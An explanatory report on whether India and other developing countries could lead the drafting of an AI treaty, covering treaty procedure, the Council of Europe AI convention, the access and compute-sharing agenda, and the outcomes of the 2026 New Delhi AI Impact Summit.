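# India and developing countries as potential leaders in drafting an AI treaty

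## What would it mean to lead the drafting of an AI treaty?

An AI treaty would be a written agreement between states, binding under international law, on how they develop, use, limit or share artificial intelligence. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

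Developing countries hold most of the seats in the UN General Assembly, but almost none of them builds the most capable AI systems. Whether they could still write the terms of a treaty depends partly on what counts as writing. The lead drafter is the state, group or chair that writes a treaty's first text or controls its revisions. States can also shape a treaty from other positions, and a state that has influence in one position may have none in another.

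### Binding and voluntary texts

Most of what governments have agreed on AI is in declarations and voluntary frameworks, which are not legally binding. A declaration is a statement of shared intent that leaders or ministers issue, typically at the end of a summit. A government that ignores one may be embarrassed, but it breaks no legal duty. A voluntary framework is usually more detailed and lists practices, such as testing models before release, that governments or companies say they will follow. They can stop doing so without legal consequence.

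UN General Assembly resolutions are harder to classify because they are only recommendations to member states but have real effect within the UN. The Assembly's first two resolutions on AI, both from 2024, were recommendations. The United States led the first, with 123 co-sponsors including China, and the second concerned equal opportunities to use and benefit from AI. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025 the Assembly used a resolution to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. It can also use a resolution to open treaty negotiations, which is one reason diplomats fight so hard over nonbinding texts.

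A treaty legally binds the states that join it, but it may require little of them. Its duties can be as weak as to "encourage" something "as appropriate", and many treaties let a member leave after a few months' notice. Negotiators can also postpone difficult issues by writing a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. A framework convention is easier to agree on because states join each protocol separately, but they may never agree on any protocols.

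### The states and their demands

India is the world's most populous country and hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), a survey of how poorer regions take part in AI rule-making, describes India as building significant AI capabilities of its own. India belongs to the Group of 77 but also negotiates for itself.

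The Group of 77 is the bloc in which developing countries coordinate their positions at the UN. Founded in 1964, it now has more than 130 members and usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". It is a caucus, so it cannot sign a treaty or compel a member to vote with it.

The African Union has 55 member countries, most of which also belong to the Group of 77. Its Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that lays a foundation for a binding regional instrument. In UN negotiations, African states usually act through a separate caucus, the African Group.

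The major AI states are the United States and China, whose companies develop nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States has been wary of UN work on AI. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

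Developing countries ask for three linked things, which together form the access agenda: access, capacity-building and benefit-sharing. Access means use of AI resources, including models, data and above all compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Okolo and Raji cite figures that put almost half of the world's data centres in the United States. Capacity-building is help with the skills, institutions, data and infrastructure that a country needs to build, test, use and regulate AI. Benefit-sharing is a commitment to pass on part of the gains from AI, as money, technology, services or use of computing power. A country can get one of these without the others. For example, a ministry with no engineers can do little with free hours in a foreign data centre, and having trained engineers does not entitle a country to a share of the revenue from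 AI.

Treaty law could also include frontier-risk rules, which aim to prevent severe harm from frontier AI through measures such as mandatory testing, incident reports, limits on capabilities and outside verification.

### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty usually starts with a mandate, a decision by an international body to open talks. The mandate fixes the subject, the deadline and often whether the result will be binding. Whoever proposes it has the first chance to set the agenda, and a subject left out of the mandate is hard to add later. A bloc of countries can make such a proposal together. In November 2024, Nigeria introduced a UN resolution on international tax cooperation on behalf of the African Group, and a General Assembly committee approved it by 125 votes to 9, according to the tax news site RegFollower.

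Then somebody has to write the text. The chair of the talks often does this with help from the secretariat, the permanent staff who support the negotiations. Whoever writes the text has a considerable advantage, because other delegations have to argue for each change and wording that nobody contests stays. A chair also decides when to circulate a new version and which compromise to put in it.

Recent talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, illustrate how far this power reaches. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states held a conference in Geneva in November 2026 to decide on a negotiating mandate. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, wrote the draft mandate. He proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in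 a draft protocol. A cross-regional group of seven countries had wanted twenty-five days and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The conference kept Schialer's two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. Governmental experts will instead write an "international instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

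Once negotiation begins, delegation size and money matter. A delegation of two cannot follow parallel meetings for weeks, so small states rely on a bloc to speak for them and must first settle their differences within it. Some cannot afford to attend at all. Zambia abstained on a UN resolution about AI governance in late November 2026 because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the UN's next global dialogue on AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Hosts also have influence because they run the schedule and the informal talks, and decide who can enter the country. Xinhua reported that the Palestinian president missed the September debate in New York for a second year because of US visa measures.

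Adoption is when the negotiating states settle the treaty's final wording. It does not yet bind any state, but the rule for adopting decisions can determine the outcome. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on AI weapons, by Løvold's count. Three weeks later in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a treaty mandate. Choosing the forum is therefore a way to influence a treaty before drafting begins.

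States sign a treaty after it is adopted. A signatory declares its intention to join, and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. To become a full party, it must ratify the treaty by completing the approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then depositing a formal document. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The drafters choose that number and can also specify which states must be among them.

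After that, a secretariat has to run the treaty. It prepares the meetings, collects national reports and drafts the papers that members discuss, so the organisation that houses and funds the secretariat continues to influence the text long after negotiations end.

### Agenda, pen and ratification

Setting the agenda, drafting the text and securing ratification require different strengths. Setting the agenda takes a cause and enough allies to make others discuss it. Brazil, Mexico and Panama managed that on autonomous weapons in a group with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, JURIST reported. The group still left Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Drafting the text takes trust and technical skill more than power, which is why a Peruvian diplomat could do it on an issue that divides the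 world's largest armies.

Ratification is the hardest step for developing countries to deliver, because the ratifications that matter most may be those of other governments. A treaty on access to AI resources needs to be ratified by the states that have them. Suppose the Group of 77 wrote a treaty that required parties to share compute and took effect after fifty ratifications. The group's own members could bring it into force in a few years, but it would bind only the states that had joined. If neither the United States nor China had joined, most of the world's frontier compute would be outside the treaty.

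### The Council of Europe convention

The most developed example of an AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and in 2022 a successor committee began to draft one. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and opened it for signature that September.

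Parties to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems violate, and report within two years of joining on what they have done. The rules apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The full text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), leaves out national defence, exempts national security work, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Much of what worries people about frontier AI happens during that research, before release. The convention also includes little of the access agenda, with no clause on money, technology transfer or compute.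 The closest provision encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with the convention and join it.

Joining the convention is harder for a country that did not help draft it. Council of Europe members, the European Union and the non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Five of those non-member states are Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Any other state must wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties, so a single party could keep India out. India would also have to accept the text largely as it stands, because the convention allows no reservations except a narrow one for federal states, and any amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where India has no seat. Parties from outside the organisation must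 still help pay for the meetings.

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Two of them belong to the Group of 77: Uruguay, which signed in September 2025, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is also a Council of Europe member. India, China and all African states had not signed. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. Only the European Union has ratified, in May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău described in CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. The Council of Europe controlled the agenda, the drafting and the secretariat, but the convention was still four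 ratifications short two years after it opened for signature.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, no international body had a public mandate to negotiate a global AI treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states in November for a global framework within a year, but his request did not itself open negotiations. The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons came closest to such a mandate, but it covers only one military use of AI and leaves open the legal form of any agreement.

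Few binding texts existed either. The Council of Europe convention was one, though it was not yet in force at the October count. Another was the agreement founding China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but it is one bloc's law, not a treaty open to others.

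Even a modest resolution was proving divisive at the UN. Russia's draft, on which Zambia abstained, would affirm the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI for development and address support for the scientific panel and global dialogue. It contained no treaty mandate. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting the rules for it. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union objected that it tried to steer a separate UN process before substantive discussions had begun. EconoTimes reported that the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Mexico voted in favour and Paraguay against. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least fifty of them did not vote in favour.

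## What do developing countries want an AI treaty to give them?

Much of the argument over Russia's draft resolution was about procedure, but there is less dispute about what poorer countries lack. Participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI diplomacy strongly emphasized capacity-building, financing, skills, data and compute, according to the meeting's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). To put these into a treaty, drafters would have to turn each one into a duty and specify which states owe it, how much, to whom and by when.

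### The gap in numbers

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the UN scientific panel's first assessment. That leaves about a tenth for everyone else. A Brazilian speaker said in *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), that Brazil has roughly 0.2% of global computing power and 1% of the world's data centres.

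The gap in use is much narrower. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). About two billion people had no internet connection, but millions of people in poorer countries already use AI that runs on somebody else's machines, and their governments have little say over how it works.

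Many developing countries also get a worse product. Models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network. One cause is the training data. Panellists at the New Delhi summit said that less than 2% of global datasets represent sub-Saharan Africa, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026).

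Poorer countries are also less able to respond when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, citing the World Bank's latest *World Development Report* (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). There are more than three times as many high-income countries, but they still average about six teams each, compared with one for every four low-income countries.

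### The UN panel's brief on capacity-building

In November 2026 the UN scientific panel published a brief on how countries can close these gaps. It concluded that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel said the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models were still uncertain. But systems designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, UNIN reported.

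The panel also found that data receives the least investment, although data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value. A ministry that has collected and checked recordings of farmers speaking a local dialect can reuse them with each new model, whereas its chips will be out of date in a few years. The panel said a country with good local data and rented compute can adapt an open language model at modest cost.

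The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives similar advice, recommending "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It adds that countries also have to adapt imported tools to local languages, institutions and data.

The panel also suggested that countries on this path can avoid many AI risks. This is plausible for the risks of systems that a government chooses to use, but this path does not protect a country from a cyberattack launched from abroad with a frontier model. Gill's point about incident teams was that such risks cross borders. The advice also assumes that open models stay good enough for the tasks that matter, which is up to the companies that publish them.

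### Shared pools of chips

In a regional compute pool, several countries would share one set of chips and divide the computing time. They would first choose an operator, which could buy the chips or rent them from a cloud company. They would then agree on a budget and each member's contribution, and donors might cover the poorest members' shares. A committee would award computing time to universities, ministries and firms. Their staff would log in remotely, and the operator would track the hours they used. The country hosting the machines would have extra influence, because a court order or power cut there could shut them down.

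India already has a national chip pool. According to its communications minister, quoted in IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), the government has brought more than 38,000 high-end chips into the pool at about a third of the global average cost and is adding 20,000. Digital Watch's *Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* notes that the government subsidises the pool, so taxpayers probably fund some of the saving. The Internet Governance Forum session looked to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, as a model for a cross-border pool, according to Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide*. Speakers at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026 also proposed chip pools.

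If ten countries rented 1,000 chips for a year and shared them equally, they would have 8.76 million chip-hours (1,000 chips for 8,760 hours each). Each country would get 876,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 100 chips running day and night.

At $3 per chip-hour, the pool would cost $26.3 million a year, or $2.6 million per member. If $3 were the global average and the members got the same discount as India, the total would fall to $8.8 million, or just under $900,000 each. The discount is the Indian minister's figure. The $3 price, the number of members and the equal shares are assumptions, and the price is assumed to include electricity and staff. Each extra dollar per chip-hour would add $8.76 million a year. If the chips sat idle 30% of the time, each useful hour would cost about 43% more.

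A hundred chips would let a national university adapt open models and test foreign ones. They would not make the country a frontier developer, since the leading companies train on tens of thousands of chips or more.

### The Global Fund

The proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building could pay for such pools. A UN advisory body recommended a fund in September 2024, and Guterres set out a design the following July in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund was still a proposal when he spoke in Bridgetown in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

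Guterres proposed a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to be spent over two to four years. Governments and foundations would contribute voluntarily. The money would go first to countries with almost no AI capacity, which typically have unreliable power and internet, few usable datasets and no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The fund would bring each country up to a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, and then close.

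A country would apply to the fund with a plan and a budget. Independent experts would assess the application, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other interested groups would guide the decisions. The fund could pay in advance or release money as a country met agreed targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria ties payments to targets and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

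The AI fund would be small for the number of countries that might need it. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked and developing, or small islands. If the fund had $1 billion, lasted four years and treated all 92 equally, each would receive about $2.7 million a year. Renting the 100 chips in the example above, at the assumed $3 an hour each, would use nearly all of that. With $3 billion over two years, each country would receive about $16 million a year and could also pay for teachers, datasets and testers.

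Guterres's plan leaves open how many seats donors and recipients would have on the committee. A treaty could set those numbers. For recipients, the voting rule may matter as much as the size of the fund, because whoever controls the committee can decide that a country needs training courses when it asked for a data centre.

### A levy or a share of revenue

Guterres also suggested that a group of large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion in annual transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one.

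His precedent was a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That averages about $130 million a year, far less than the AI fund would need. Passengers must also pay the charge in the countries that apply it, such as France, whereas the technology companies could stop donating at any time.

A treaty could make the levy compulsory. Each party would pass a law defining the taxable sales, collect the money from companies and transfer it to the fund. A levy on AI companies' worldwide revenue would raise the most, but it would depend on the United States, where many of those companies are based. Developing countries could instead tax AI sales in their own markets without American consent. Companies might then raise prices there, so the people the fund is meant to help would be paying for it.

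A share of AI companies' revenue or profit would come closer to benefit-sharing than a fixed contribution, because payments would grow as the companies earned more. It would also make the fund's income less predictable and give companies a reason to book revenue in countries outside the treaty.

Guterres's report also describes ways to make money available sooner. Gavi's donors make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The method suits buildings and power lines better than chips, because donors could still be paying for the chips long after they were obsolete. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI skills and infrastructure.

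### Technology, models, people and data

Technology transfer means passing on equipment, know-how or the right to use an invention. It is difficult to write into an AI treaty because private companies own most of the technology. A government can promise to share its own technology, but to get a company to share, it must pay the company, pass a law, or attach conditions to its subsidies and contracts.

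Countries negotiate some transfers one deal at a time. At the New Delhi summit, the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set up a large AI supercomputer in India. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is paying, the American company Cerebras is a partner, and the machine will use American chips under Indian rules that require data to stay in India. A treaty could offer similar terms to countries less attractive to investors than India.

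Open models are cheaper to share. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough compute can run and modify it. The developer pays for training, and the user pays only to run and adapt the model. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) argues that governments should ensure that at least one fully open model stays close to the frontier and support it with public compute.

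A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. This protects a country against being cut off, but it also means nobody can withdraw a dangerous model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, based on how safe a model has proved to be and the context of its use. Under a treaty with such tiers, the body that ran the safety tests would also control how much access developing countries got.

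Training places are easy to count and fairly cheap. By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Senegal, had nominated institutions to a new capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Such a network could match trainees with places, and donors could pay for travel and teaching.

It is harder to establish whether the training works. The United Nations report says that more than 87% of graduates of a German programme for policymakers implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But it gives no comparison group, and governments probably send officials who are already working on a strategy. People who acquire technical skills may also leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. A treaty that measured training only by the number of certificates awarded could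 train staff for companies in rich countries. The UN report suggests incentives for graduates to stay and for experts abroad to teach in their home countries.

Shared datasets raise the question of who controls them. A central archive can work well. UK Biobank, for example, provides health data to 30,000 researchers worldwide under strict privacy rules. Digital Watch reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed federated learning at the New Delhi summit. In this method, each region trains a model on its own computers and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them. The region keeps its data but needs its own compute to take part. A treaty would still have to specify whether contributors get money, free use of the resulting model, or only credit.

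### Local safety testing

Local testing addresses the language gap. Native speakers write prompts, including some that seek dangerous help, and judge what a good answer would be. Testers run the model on these prompts and compare the results with those in English. The ministry that wants to use the system then decides whether to buy it, demand changes or refuse. According to Boechat, the UN panel advised countries to test systems in local languages and dialects before using them in public services.

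This costs far less than a data centre, and the test set can be reused on the next model. But testers need enough access to the system, and the company has to act on what they find. A treaty could require both. Testing before use is not yet routine in rich countries either. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

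Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that buyers' right to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of sale, allAfrica reported. A government that found a serious fault after deployment could then act without waiting for the developer, though it would need a fallback for the services that depended on the model.

### Voluntary aid or legal duty

Every source of money in Guterres's plan for the fund is voluntary. A voluntary scheme can start without ratifications, and governments that would refuse a binding obligation may still contribute. But the money may not arrive. The United Nations report noted that several recent AI funds, including a planned $60 billion for Africa, were still preliminary and that some announcements did not clearly identify who would pay.

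A treaty would help only if its duties were strict. The table gives a loose and a strict version of each provision. The wording and numbers are illustrative and do not come from any government's draft.

| Provision | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Compute pool | Parties should consider offering spare compute. | Each party listed in the annex shall supply one million chip-hours a year. |
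| Global Fund | Parties in a position to do so may contribute. | Each listed party shall pay an assessed share every year, and recipients shall hold half the votes. |
| Levy | Parties may invite companies to donate. | Each party shall collect 0.05% of listed AI sales and transfer it to the fund. |
| Technology transfer | Parties shall promote transfer on mutually agreed terms. | A party that subsidises an AI system shall require the developer to license it at cost to public bodies in listed countries. |
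| Open models | Parties recognise the value of open models. | A party shall publish the weights of any model it funds that passes an agreed safety test. |
| Training | Parties shall endeavour to offer training. | Each listed party shall fund 200 places a year, and home institutions shall choose the trainees. |
| Datasets | Parties should share data where appropriate. | A party that trains a model on a shared dataset shall give the contributor free use of it. |
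| Safety testing | Parties shall encourage developers to assist testers. | A party shall require its developers to give a buyer's testers access 60 days before public use. |

The strict versions would be worth more to developing countries, but the states that would have to pay are the most likely to stay out. A possible compromise, modelled on Gavi's bonds, would let donors choose whether to pledge and how much, but legally bind them to pay once they had pledged. Recipients would then have a predictable income, and no parliament would have to accept a contribution set by other countries.

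### Access, ownership and dependence

Developing countries could ask for access to AI systems or for infrastructure of their own. Renting access is cheaper, and the UN panel and the World Bank both think a country can do a lot with adapted models. But a country that only rents has little control. According to The Next Web, the panel warned in its July assessment that poorer nations could be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

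Ownership reduces that problem but does not remove it. A supplier cannot easily take back chips already in a national data centre, but it can refuse to sell replacements, and its government can block them with export controls. Joshi cites a finding that a single American company, Nvidia, supplied the chips for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects that one think tank tracked worldwide. She concludes that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries and that they should manage their dependence instead.

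Subsidised access could make the dependence worse. Under one option in the United Nations report, companies would provide services at cost or below the market price and gain access to new markets and talent in return. A ministry might use discounted cloud credits to build its tax or health records system and find, when the credits ran out, that switching suppliers cost more than paying the full price. The company would have gained a customer, and the donor could still record the credits as aid. But a ministry that turned down the credits might have no system at all, and its staff would learn nothing about running one.

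The terms of the subsidy therefore matter a great deal. The World Bank advises countries to ensure their national systems work with several providers. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tanks that advise the G7 group of rich democracies, recommends common purchasing rules that require AI systems to be open to audit, work with other systems and let customers take their data elsewhere. G7 governments are large enough customers to insist on such terms, but most developing countries would need to buy together or have them written into a treaty.

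## What did the 2026 New Delhi summit agree, and was it a step toward a treaty?

India had a chance to put such terms to other governments in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul and Paris, and the first in a developing country. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government.

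The summit's main result was the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, a text of fewer than a thousand words. It is separate from the New Delhi Declaration that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued in September.

### What the declaration contains

The version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published has seven themes, which India called chakras. They are democratising AI resources; economic growth and social good; secure and trusted AI; science; access for social empowerment; human capital (mostly skills and training); and resilience, innovation and efficiency (mostly energy use).

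In each part, the participants generally explain why the subject matters and then "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document implies neither approval nor a promise to act on it.

The access agenda appears mainly in the part on AI resources, where the participants "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" so that all countries can develop, adopt and deploy AI, and take note of a charter on the subject. The declaration contains nothing on compute, funding or technology transfer, and does not refer to developing countries as a group. No government undertakes to provide anything here, whereas even a loosely worded treaty clause names something that parties should do.

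The participants also promise to respect national sovereignty as they work towards a shared understanding of AI, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. A poor country can read the promise about sovereignty as protection against rules written elsewhere, while the United States can read it as protection against global regulation.

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the agreed text. The part on secure and trusted AI refers to "potential security aspects" and recognises the importance of security, technical solutions, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies "that enable innovation". It does not mention severe harm from frontier AI, mandatory testing or incident reports.

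The earlier summits put more emphasis on safety. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before deployment, and at Seoul governments called for a network of safety institutes. The Paris statement focused more on sustainability, human rights and inclusion. Counting words is a crude test because "secure" can overlap in meaning with "safe", but the rest of the New Delhi text also suggests less emphasis on safety.

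### Who endorsed it

Published totals of signatories differ mostly because governments kept joining. On 20 February, the statement had more than 70 signatories, and India's IT minister delayed its release by a day to get more, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 88 signatories the next day, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

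Bangladesh brought the total to 89 countries and organisations, the number on the copy of the list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala raised it to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's later list adds only Colombia, for a total of 90 countries and the two organisations. India's IT ministry had confirmed that total of 92 by 2 March, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026).

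Two other figures reflect different ways of counting. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* gives "89 countries and the EU", which is the total of 91 without IFAD. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

India did not get a common position from the developing countries in New Delhi. About 40 of the 90 countries on the list belong to the Group of 77, and they make up less than a third of its members. Twelve are African. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list, and neither is the African Union, although its Commission had endorsed the Paris statement.

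### The support of the United States and China

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as they had the one at Bletchley. China was missing from the Seoul declaration, and in Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China and India backed, as The Wire reported. Russia, which had been absent at Bletchley, also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A treaty on compute or frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, which have most of both.

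This required a text that committed neither of them to anything. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, head of the US delegation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The US still endorsed the declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration did not test this, because it included no funding duty or review body.

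It is harder to establish which governments asked for which changes. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated to EU governments on 10 February, does not show this. It differs from the final version only in small corrections and the list of endorsers, so negotiators had settled the wording more than a week before the leaders met. India may have wanted a soft text too. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, places India closer to the American model than to the European one, because India emphasised opportunity over risk and did not promote binding regulation.

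China's endorsement may also mean less than it seems. Jett and Perlo (2026) noted in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that neither China nor the United States sent its head of state, and that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

### The attached initiatives

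IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the Indian government's official list, contains twelve documents, including the declaration. Support fell sharply when governments had to opt in to something specific. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources, had 25 endorsers by the end of April, according to Singh and colleagues. CPPR reports that 24 countries backed a set of principles on retraining workers, and that 20 countries and UNICEF backed an alliance on inclusion. A network of scientific institutions started with 19 partner countries, according to The Arunachal Times' *India ready to lead AI revolution*. All of these are voluntary.

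The Global AI Impact Commons is a repository of successful AI projects. Each entry uses a standard format that covers the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. It requires modest resources, and it is now being piloted in African countries because many of them share India's common-law tradition.

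Singh and colleagues argue that the repository needs continuous checking, a permanent institution and stable funding, and should include failed projects. These would be especially useful to a ministry deciding what to buy, because successes alone do not show how often similar projects went wrong. Carnegie India helped to build the repository, so its generally favourable view is not independent.

The Trusted AI Commons is closer to a safety measure. It would collect evaluation tools, benchmarks, and methods for auditing systems and red-teaming them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. CPPR counted 22 countries and UNICEF as endorsers, including Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and Britain, but not the United States. A ministry in Nigeria could use the tools to check a system before buying it, but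 the Commons would not give the ministry a right to examine a foreign company's model.

### Company pledges

Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, which could help governments study AI's effects on jobs and productivity. They also pledged to strengthen the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

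The language pledge addresses a real grievance of developing countries. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy. But the companies kept "flexibility" in their choice of tools and evaluation methods, according to Global Government Forum. A company could test a few languages by its own method and plausibly claim to have kept the pledge.

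These pledges also differ from the commitments sixteen companies signed at Seoul. The New Delhi pledges concern how people use AI and how well it works for them, while the three intended outcomes of the Seoul commitments all concerned frontier safety, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### What followed

There is little evidence that the summit's commitments have been carried out. The Impact Commons had entries by the end of April, but its long-term funding and host institution were still undecided. Companies were supposed to report on their pledges through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary scheme run by the OECD. In May, South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, still described the findings on AI use as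 expected from the companies. GPAI, an AI partnership of governments linked to the OECD, planned to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, according to its co-chairs' New Delhi statement (GPAI, 2026).

The summit's voluntary principles may change little, even in India. India signed the principles on resilient and efficient AI, which favour careful use of energy and water. Singh and colleagues pointed out in April that a company could still build a data centre in India without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and that the government's 2023 efficiency guidelines for such centres carried no penalties. They cite estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025.

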